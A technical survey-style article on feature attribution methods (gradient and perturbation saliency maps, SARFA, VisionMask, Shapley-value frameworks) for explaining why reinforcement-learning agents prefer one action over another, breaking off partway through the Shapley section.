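# Feature attribution for explaining why a reinforcement-learning agent prefers one action to another

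## What it means to explain an agent's preference

Feature attribution in reinforcement learning is a group of methods for explaining why a trained program ranks one possible action above another. The methods give each feature a number for its share of that ranking. A feature is either a part of the situation the program observes or a part of the future it predicts. These methods belong to the wider field of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from that field and sorted them by whether they explain a whole strategy, a sequence of actions or a single action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three earlier surveys and counted fewer papers on single actions (105) than on whole strategies (192).

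### Reinforcement learning and action values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error inside an environment, such as a game or a simulated machine. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and takes one of the available actions. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, including reward that arrives long after the action that earned it.

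Later rewards usually count for less. The discounted return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 that arrives fifty steps after the next one adds about 60.5 to the return.

The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive, averaged over possible futures, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. An agent acts greedily if it always takes the action with the highest action value.

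In a very small environment the agent can keep a table with one entry for each state and action. A video game has far too many states for that, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known design, the deep Q-network or DQN. Their network took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had one output for each action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. After an action brought reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, training moved the network's output for that action towards

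$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. During training the agent sometimes acted at random, so that it also gathered experience of actions it ranked low. The same design beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

Each output of such a network is a single number that combines every reward the agent might collect for the rest of the game. The network has no separate output for points gained, damage avoided or time lost.

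### Three recurring tasks

Most of the experiments on explaining preferences use a few simulated tasks.

In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a small rocket on a pad. At each step it can fire the main engine, fire the left or right side engine, or do nothing. It observes eight numbers, which Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* lists as two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground.

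In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, each step earns one point, and the attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

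The Atari games, such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, were made for a 1980s console. A DQN agent learns to play them using only the screen pixels and changes in the score. The set of games grew from the first seven to 57 by 2020. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that researchers reported success on the larger set that year, using a controller that steered the learning in each game.

### Preferences and contrast actions

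In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) define an agent as preferring action $a$ to action $b$ in state $s$ when $Q(s,a) > Q(s,b)$. The size of the preference is the difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$.

Suppose a lander is falling fast, and its network outputs invented values of 62.0 for firing the main engine and 49.5 for doing nothing. The agent fires the engine. Saying that 62.0 is greater than 49.5 only restates the choice. The gap of 12.5 might come from a better chance of landing safely, or it might come entirely from the small rewards the task gives for slowing down, with the landing contributing nothing. An operator would trust those two agents very differently. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give a similar example from a racing game in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. When the car swerves,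 the action values do not show whether the swerve brings it closer to the goal or keeps it from hitting an obstacle.

The difference matters more than either value alone, partly because adding the same amount to every action value in a state does not change the greedy choice. Much of the 62.0 may be reward that the lander would collect whichever engine it fired, and an explanation of the whole 62.0 would then mostly describe things that did not affect the choice.

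According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological work on human explanation, most authors hold that "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q out. P is called the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Rachum and colleagues illustrate the same rule with a barn fire. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not burn, so a useful answer is something that only the burnt barn had, such as a lit cigarette in the hay.

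The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. According to the 2017 survey, they think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and want to know the causal chain behind it. The dispute matters little for a greedy agent, which chooses by comparing listed alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, the foil is a contrast action, a rejected action that is compared with the chosen one. Changing the contrast action can change the explanation completely. Lin and colleagues examined a Lunar Lander state in which the rocket was descending fast and rotating clockwise, and their agent ranked the main engine first. The agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing almost entirely because of predicted velocity. It preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have sped up the dangerous rotation, because of both predicted velocity and the prospect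 of landing. The right engine was nearly tied with the main engine, and the small preference, which Lin and colleagues call "more arbitrary", was based on distance to the pad and where the right leg would come down. The runner-up is not always the best contrast, since someone surprised that the lander fired an engine at all needs the comparison with doing nothing.

Some of the evidence that people benefit from contrast comes from a different sort of agent, one that chooses actions from explicitly programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that contrastive explanations of these agents were significantly shorter than full ones, and that their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. Participants who read contrastive explanations reported more trust and better understanding, though they preferred them only in some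 scenarios. These self-ratings can rise without any gain in understanding. In some scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who saw a full one. The study recommends letting the user name the foil, which is easy in Lunar Lander because there are only three other actions.

Another kind of contrast compares two situations. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why this rather than that?" from "why this here, when something else happened there?". An operator might ask why the lander fired its engine now when it coasted through an almost identical state a moment ago. A preference between two actions in one state does not answer this question, because the question compares two states.

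Some faults do not show up in any single preference. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that answers one request in ten with *The Final Countdown*. Each recommendation may be reasonable, and only the frequency needs explaining.

### Features of the present and features of the future

An attribution is a number, positive or negative, that gives a feature's contribution to an output or a preference. For a preference, a positive number means the feature favoured the chosen action, and a negative number means it favoured the contrast action. Two different kinds of things can serve as features.

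A state feature is one part of what the agent currently observes, such as a speed, a chess piece or a pixel. An attribution over state features identifies which parts of the current situation mattered. Researchers often compute it with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. How much a person learns from an attribution depends on what the features are. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) condensed Atari screens into 16 numbers and attributed the agent's actions to those, but the numbers have no plain meaning. The features of Lunar Lander are physical quantities, so a person can understand an attribution to "angle" directly.

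An outcome feature is a measurable property of the future, such as damage taken or fuel used, whose accumulated amount the agent predicts. Attributing a preference to outcome features shows which predicted consequences mattered. Some methods use the components of the reward as outcome features. For instance, Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is a version of the Lunar Lander task that returns four reward components instead of one total: the result of the landing, a "shaping" reward that guides the agent on the way down, and separate penalties for main-engine and side-engine fuel use. Other methods let the designer choose properties that need not be rewards, such as time spent in a region, and train the agent to predict them with general value functions. In both cases, the designer has to specify the features and build them into the agent before training. Lin and colleagues defend this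 requirement on the grounds that many applications already have meaningful features, and that without them an explanation can only refer to low-level input.

The falling lander shows how far apart the two answers can be. The agent prefers the main engine to doing nothing by 12.5. An attribution over state features might give +11 to the present downward speed, +3 to the height, +1 to the rotation and −1 to everything else. These add up to 14 and not to 12.5, because a Shapley attribution starts from the preference the agent would show on average if it knew none of the features, in this example −1.5. An attribution over outcomes might give +10 to a slower descent, +5.5 to a better chance of landing and −3 to fuel, and these do add up to 12.5. (All these figures are again invented.)

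Both lists would be right. An operator learns from the list of state features that the engine fired because the lander was falling fast, and could check whether the agent was using its instrument readings sensibly. That list has no entry for fuel, because fuel is not among the eight numbers the agent observes. The list of outcomes shows the trade, 3 points of fuel for 15.5 points of other benefits, but not which instrument readings led the agent to predict those benefits. The word "velocity" can appear in both lists with different meanings. As a state feature, it is the lander's current speed, while in the experiment by Lin and colleagues the outcome feature of that name was the predicted change in speed from that moment on.

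*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* argues that extracting and displaying causes is attribution, not yet explanation, because people look for the one or two causes that bear on their question. A list of eight feature contributions may suit an engineer, but when the features are thousands of pixels, someone has to select the relevant ones.

### What the agent computed and what is really better

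An attribution of either kind describes a calculation. The same survey distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows why the decision is good, and need not describe how anyone arrived at it. For a reinforcement-learning agent, an explanation can easily differ from a justification, because "action value" can refer to three quantities. The network's output, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, is an estimate. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average return the agent would collect by taking the action and then following its own policy. $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the average return available from the same action with the best possible choices afterwards. A greedy agent acts on $\hat{Q}$, so it can prefer the action whose true value is lower.

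Under Lunar Lander's published rewards, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, a safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. Ten extra frames of engine fire therefore subtract 3 points, and landing is worth 200 points more than crashing. Leaving aside discounting and the other rewards, the burn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of landing by more than 1.5 percentage points. Suppose it would raise that chance by 10 percentage points, but the agent estimates only 1. The agent then prefers to coast because it expects the burn to lose 1 point overall, when the burn would actually gain 17 on average.

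A faithful attribution of the preference for coasting would give fuel +3 and landing −2, because those are the values the agent computed. The true value for landing is −20, so the agent weighed a real advantage against a real disadvantage but underestimated the disadvantage by a factor of ten. An explanation that gave −20 would describe the flight accurately but hide the agent's error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found an actual fault of this kind in a Lunar Lander agent that preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine and then crashed. The attribution showed that the preference came from avoiding penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

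Even a perfectly accurate action value measures only the reward the designers wrote down. Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1 during training to keep learning stable across games, and noted that this left the agent unable to tell large rewards from small ones. An attribution for such an agent might correctly show that it gave up one large gain in score for two small ones, which would not be a mistake under the reward it learned from.

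A reader can recognize the line "landing −2" as an error only if they know from physics, experience or running the simulation forward that ten more frames of engine fire help a falling lander far more than that.

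## Changing the input to see which parts affect the chosen action

One way to find which state features matter to an agent is to change part of what it observes and measure how much its output changes. Most agents studied this way play games from screen images, so researchers usually show the results as a saliency map, a picture of the input with the important parts highlighted. The basic methods date from 2015 to 2019.

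### Gradients

The smallest change is a tiny shift in the brightness of one pixel. The calculus that trains a neural network also gives, for every pixel, the rate at which an output would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Around the current screen $s_0$, the action value is then roughly linear in the pixels:

$$Q(s,a) \approx Q(s_0,a) + w^\top (s - s_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

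A gradient saliency map colours each pixel according to the size of its entry in $w$.

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) drew such maps for a network that splits the action value into two parts. The state value $V(s)$ estimates how good the situation is, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ estimates how far the value of action $a$ is above or below $V(s)$. They mapped $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ and, for the top-ranked action, $|\nabla_s A(s,a)|$. In the racing game Enduro, the state-value map highlighted the road, the score, and the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead.

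The two maps differ because much of an action's value can be reward that the agent expects whichever action it takes, as with the falling lander. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

Gradient maps take little compute but often look like scattered noise. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest this is because the gradient points towards the pixel change that would move the output fastest, which usually leads to an image the game could never produce. Later work reduces the noise in several ways. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the gradient over 20 copies of the screen with random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad. Saulières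 describes maps that work from the network's inner pattern detectors instead of single pixels. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, and they cannot explain a program without a usable gradient, such as a conventional chess engine.

### Blurring regions and removing objects

Perturbation methods make a larger change and need only the agent's inputs and outputs. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues had two kinds of output: an estimate of the state's value, and a raw score for each action, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To score the location $(i,j)$ on a frame $I$, the method first blends the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

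$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + \text{blur}(I) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M_{ij}$ is a soft spot that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades out over several pixels. The result is the original frame with one smudge. The agent then processes the smudged frame, with its earlier frames left alone, and the method records how far the outputs moved:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

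where $\pi_u$ is the list of logits. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 smudges for an 80 by 80 frame. Enlarging the grid of scores to the size of the screen gives one map for the policy and another for the state value.

The blur is meant to remove information without adding any. In Pong, blurring the ball only makes its position less certain, while covering it with a grey square would hide it but also add a new object with sharp edges to the screen.

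Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the method could reveal a cue they had planted. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps for the hinted agents highlighted the hint pixels. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. When the students also saw the maps, the share who picked the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and the share who picked the hinted agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%.

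The maps also helped with debugging. Those for several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with whole objects instead of patches of pixels. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of them, paints one object over with the background colour, and computes

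$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. A positive $w$ means that the object raises the value of the chosen action, and a negative $w$ means that it lowers it. The squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues lose this distinction.

In a study with 40 participants, object maps did not make people better at predicting Pac-Man's next turn. Those who saw the maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw ordinary screenshots. Results varied widely between scenes. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some dots. The screenshot group did better in another scene. The maps did not show the walls or identify the objects, which may have cancelled out some of their benefit.

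### Why the queen lights up

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show what is wrong with both scores. The chess engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. There the bishop, protected by a white knight on a4, traps Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5. The method perturbs a chess position by removing one piece and having the engine value the moves again.

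White's own queen, on d1, plays no part in the trap, but removing it leaves White losing badly, which sharply lowers the value of every move, including Bb6. Both maps therefore mark the queen as important. The object score is large because $Q(s,\text{Bb6})$ has fallen, and the state-value score is large because $V(s)$ has fallen.

Removing Black's pawn on c6 causes a different problem. It doesn't change the value of Bb6, but it makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. The policy score highlights the pawn because it adds up changes across all moves, whereas the object score doesn't because it is based only on the chosen move.

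### SARFA

Puri and colleagues propose a score called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution", that is meant to leave out both pieces. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $s'$ the state after the perturbation. SARFA first turns the action values into shares with a softmax and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

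If a perturbation lowers every value by the same amount, the shares do not change and $\Delta p$ is zero. Removing the queen therefore contributes nothing to $\Delta p$ insofar as it lowers the value of all moves equally.

To deal with the pawn, SARFA computes a second set of shares that leaves out the chosen action:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat a$$

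It then measures how much the perturbation has rearranged these remaining actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ equals 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and it shrinks towards 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

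$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In this example, an agent values actions A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. It chooses A, whose softmax share is 0.665. The table shows three ways that removing a feature could change these values, and what happens in each case. The squared-change score is calculated here using the action values as logits.

| Values after removal (A, B, C) | Squared change over all actions | Drop in A's value | SARFA | Drop in A's lead over B |
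|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (only A falls) | 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 1, 0, −1 (all fall by 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 0 (only B rises) | 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 2 |

When only A's value falls, the drop in A's share, $\Delta p$, is 0.453 and $K$ is 1, so the SARFA score is 0.62. When all three values fall together, both older scores change but SARFA, as intended, does not. When only B's value rises, $\Delta p$ is 0.406. The divergence between the old and new shares of B and C is 0.170, so $K$ is 0.855 and the SARFA score is 0.55.

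This last row matches the situation of the pawn on c6, and SARFA penalizes it only mildly. The fall in A's share can even outweigh the penalty. If B's value rises to 10 instead of 3, A's share falls almost to zero while $K$ drops only to about 0.76, so the score rises to 0.71.

It is also debatable whether such a feature should be penalized. If someone asks why the agent chose A rather than B, a feature that lowers B's value is as good a reason as one that raises A's, as the last column of the table shows. In the chess position, the pawn on c6 is irrelevant to why Bb6 works, but it is part of the answer to "why Bb6 rather than Bb4?" SARFA doesn't let the user specify a contrast action, so it cannot distinguish the two questions.

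The softmax also makes the score depend on the units of reward. Suppose removing a feature lowers A from 2 to 1.5, which gives a SARFA score of about 0.21. If the designers had multiplied all rewards by 100, the values would be 200, 100 and 0, and removing the feature would lower A to 150. The agent would make the same choices, but A's share would be practically 100% with or without the feature, so the feature's SARFA score would be almost 0.

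### Chess players and chess experts

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map, a SARFA map, or a map made with one of the two older methods. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, 40.84% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with the object-score maps of Iyer and colleagues. Average times were 77.53 seconds without a map, 67.02 with SARFA maps, 70.95 with the Greydanus maps, and 102.26 with the object-score maps.

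The paper's text describes the object-score maps as marginally better than no map, but in its table, players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer over them. Either the text or the table must be wrong, and the paper gives no confidence intervals that might help readers judge how reliable the numbers are. If the table is right, a poor map makes players worse at solving the puzzles because it draws their attention to the wrong pieces.

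A puzzle also has one correct move, and a good map gives players a hint by showing which pieces matter to that move. The hint would help them whether or not the map described how Stockfish chose it.

The same limit applies to a second test. Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles, asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered to the correct move, and used the majority view as the reference. SARFA matched it better than the older methods, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. Using $\Delta p$ or $K$ alone did worse, as did combining them with other averages. When the researchers removed an unimportant piece from each board and recomputed the maps, the area was still 0.92.

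Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that agreement with experts measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. They tested five perturbation methods against the agents themselves, using DQN agents for four Atari games. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change drastically. The maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when they randomized the output layer, although that layer affects the decision most directly. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed the problem. Huber and colleagues call this the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism.

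In their other test, the researchers started with an obscured screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the advantage of the chosen action should recover quickly. When the screen started out black, SARFA did best in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.7, against 0.15 for the blur method and 0.06 for a random map. When the screen started out as random noise, SARFA scored −0.74 in Pac-Man, worse than the random map's −0.22. Its score recovered when the researchers rebuilt its maps with noise instead of black, but its results on the black screen then fell to about the level of a random map. A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage to its input.

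(The appendix by Huber and colleagues prints $K$ as the divergence itself and not as $1/(1+D_{KL})$, which would reward exactly what SARFA is supposed to penalise. This may be only a slip in the write-up.)

SARFA's inventors acknowledge further limits. Removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square, which in chess may be the entire reason for a move. It can also produce illegal positions, so the program never removes a king. The program also removes only one piece at a time. If two rooks guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and both would then score zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

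### Testing the stories people tell about maps

A saliency map shows only that changing a region changes an output, but researchers have often inferred much more from it. When a Pong map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beats a predictable opponent. In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. When the state-value map highlighted the location of a future tunnel until the tunnel was finished, they described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

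In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of these claims went beyond describing what the agent was focusing on and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

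They recommend stating such claims in a form that an experiment could refute. Each claim should specify which objects are salient, what representation this suggests the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from it. They then tested three claims by changing the game instead of the pixels. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers move objects and edit the score while still drawing a valid screen.

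The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright in the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted all the bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original saliency pattern. The general claim therefore fails, although an agent might still aim at tunnels on only one side of the screen.

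The next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the interventions. So the agent probably did use the score, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show which changes to the score would reduce the agent's reward.

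The third claim came from Amidar maps in which enemies seemed brighter when they were near the player, which would make sense if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between distance and brightness. When they moved the enemies, the correlation never exceeded 0.07 in either direction.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. Their results don't challenge the narrower reading of a map, that blurring a bright region changes the output, because this is true by construction. The approach they recommend worked well in the Ms. Pac-Man case, where the map led researchers to a suspicion about ghosts that they confirmed by inspecting the rewards.

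### VisionMask

All of these methods fix in advance how to change the input, then measure the effect of each change separately. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024; published at IJCAI 2025) introduces VisionMask, which instead trains a second neural network to find the important pixels. VisionMask takes in a screen and produces one mask for each action the agent could take. Each pixel of a mask has a value between 0 (irrelevant to that action) and 1 (important to it).

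Training works by showing the agent what each mask keeps. For action $i$ with mask $m_i$, VisionMask builds the screen

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

where $r$ is a plain filling, usually the game's background colour. It also builds the opposite screen, which keeps only what the mask throws away. The agent, whose own weights stay fixed, processes all of these. Write $z_{ij}$ for its logit for action $j$ when it sees the screen masked for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full screen. The main part of the training loss is, up to a constant factor,

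$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} \; - \; \log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first term is small when the chosen action's mask leads the agent to pick that action over the others. The second is small when that mask supports the chosen action more strongly than the masks for the other actions do. The second term provides the contrast, because it requires the mask for "jump right" to contain something that the mask for "move left" lacks.

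Two further terms prevent trivial solutions. One rewards masks for which the agent, given only the discarded pixels, assigns all actions equal probability. The other keeps the masks small, because a mask that kept the whole screen would always reproduce the agent's choice.

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on six games and driving simulations. Their simplest measure is how often the agent picks the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. In Super Mario Bros this happened 95.9% of the time with VisionMask, against 16.9% with both SARFA and the blur method. In Seaquest the figures were 99.6%, 44.8% and 44.6% respectively. SARFA came close to VisionMask in a highway driving simulation, with 97.6% against 98.1%.

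The large gaps overstate VisionMask's advantage, because its training rewards what this measure counts, while SARFA and the blur method were not designed to produce masks that an agent could play from. A fairer comparison is with Explainer, an earlier system for image classifiers that also learns its masks but does not contrast individual alternatives. VisionMask beat it in all six environments, by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the chosen action's probability, VisionMask's lead over SARFA was often slight. In the racing game Enduro, for example, VisionMask scored 32.9 and SARFA 33.3, where lower is better.

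They also removed highlighted objects from the screen to see whether the agent would choose a different action. In one scene, Mario moved left and the mask highlighted a Piranha Plant. When they painted out the plant, the agent jumped right. In another scene, removing a brick wall changed the kind of jump, while removing the ground behind Mario changed nothing. In Seaquest, removing a shark stopped the submarine from firing.

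The evidence from users is weaker. Sixty-three people saw nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and more than 89% found the maps helpful. They answered yes or no to whether each map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable, so they would also have said yes to a map that confirmed a mistaken idea of the agent. They did not have to predict what the agent would do, and they saw no maps from other methods.

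VisionMask addresses the main objection of Puri and colleagues, since its masks are specific to an action and its training penalises whatever supports all actions alike. It also evaluates pixels in combination, so it can keep two features that can substitute for each other, whereas removing features one at a time would miss both. Shapley values address the same problem by averaging over many combinations of features. The object removals partly provide the experiments that Atrey and colleagues asked for, but they cover a small number of selected scenes and change the image rather than the state of the game.

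Zuo and colleagues criticise perturbation methods because the altered screens may be physically meaningless, but a Mario screen with most of its content replaced by background colour is also something the agent never saw in training. A network that searches for pixels that can trigger an action could select fragments that do so on a nearly empty screen but contribute little to the decision on a full one.

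The mask also does not contrast the chosen action with a particular alternative. Someone who asks why Mario moved left rather than jumped right gets the same mask for "move left" as someone who asks why he moved left rather than stood still. Because the mask's entries run from 0 to 1, they cannot show that a feature counted against the chosen action. They also do not add up to the difference between two action values.

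## Shapley values for actions, returns and predictions

Methods that remove one feature at a time overlook features that can substitute for each other, such as two rooks guarding the same chess square. Shapley values deal with this by measuring what each feature adds to every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players. When researchers use them to explain an agent, the players are state features and the payoff is a number such as the probability of an action.

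### The formula and its axioms

Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(C)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $C$ are known. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is the change in output when $i$ joins the features already in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from revealing $i$, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

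Suppose a CartPole agent observes only the pole's angle and its angular velocity. In some state, using invented numbers, it pushes right with probability 1 given both features, 0.7 given only the angle, 0.6 given only the velocity, and 0.5 given neither. If the angle comes first, it adds 0.2 and the velocity then adds 0.3. If the velocity comes first, it adds 0.1 and the angle then adds 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.3 for the angle and 0.2 for the velocity. In the rook example, where either rook is enough to make a move work, each rook adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets one half.

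Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in those games.
- Symmetry: two features that make equal marginal contributions to every combination of the others get equal attributions.
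- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the rule with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third. (They also write that nullity follows from the other three axioms. It doesn't, because splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three and still gives a share to a useless feature.)

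### What happens when a feature is unknown

The axioms determine how to divide up a game only after someone has specified $v(C)$ for every subset. With a trained agent, specifying $v(C)$ is the hard part, because the agent's network needs a complete state to produce an output. The figures of 0.7 and 0.6 in the CartPole example therefore have to come from some assumption about how the agent would act on partial information.

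One option is to train new agents on only some of the features. Beechey and colleagues object that this training may never converge on a policy, and that a new agent may have little in common with the original, especially if the original performed poorly. Another option is to replace the unknown features with a placeholder. But an agent that wasn't trained with the placeholder will process it like any other number rather than as a sign that the feature is unknown.

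Beechey and colleagues average over real states instead. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), extends a conference paper they published in 2023. It starts from the steady-state distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state when it follows its policy. If only the features in $C$ are known, SVERL averages over all the states that match the current one on those features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it.

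SVERL defines separate games for three things that a person might want explained. The behaviour game explains the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

Here $S$ is a state drawn from the steady-state distribution, and $S_C = s_C$ means that $S$ matches $s$ on the features in $C$. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average approximates the full policy with a lower mean squared error than any other rule that uses only those features.

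The outcome game explains the return that the agent actually obtains from state $s$:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

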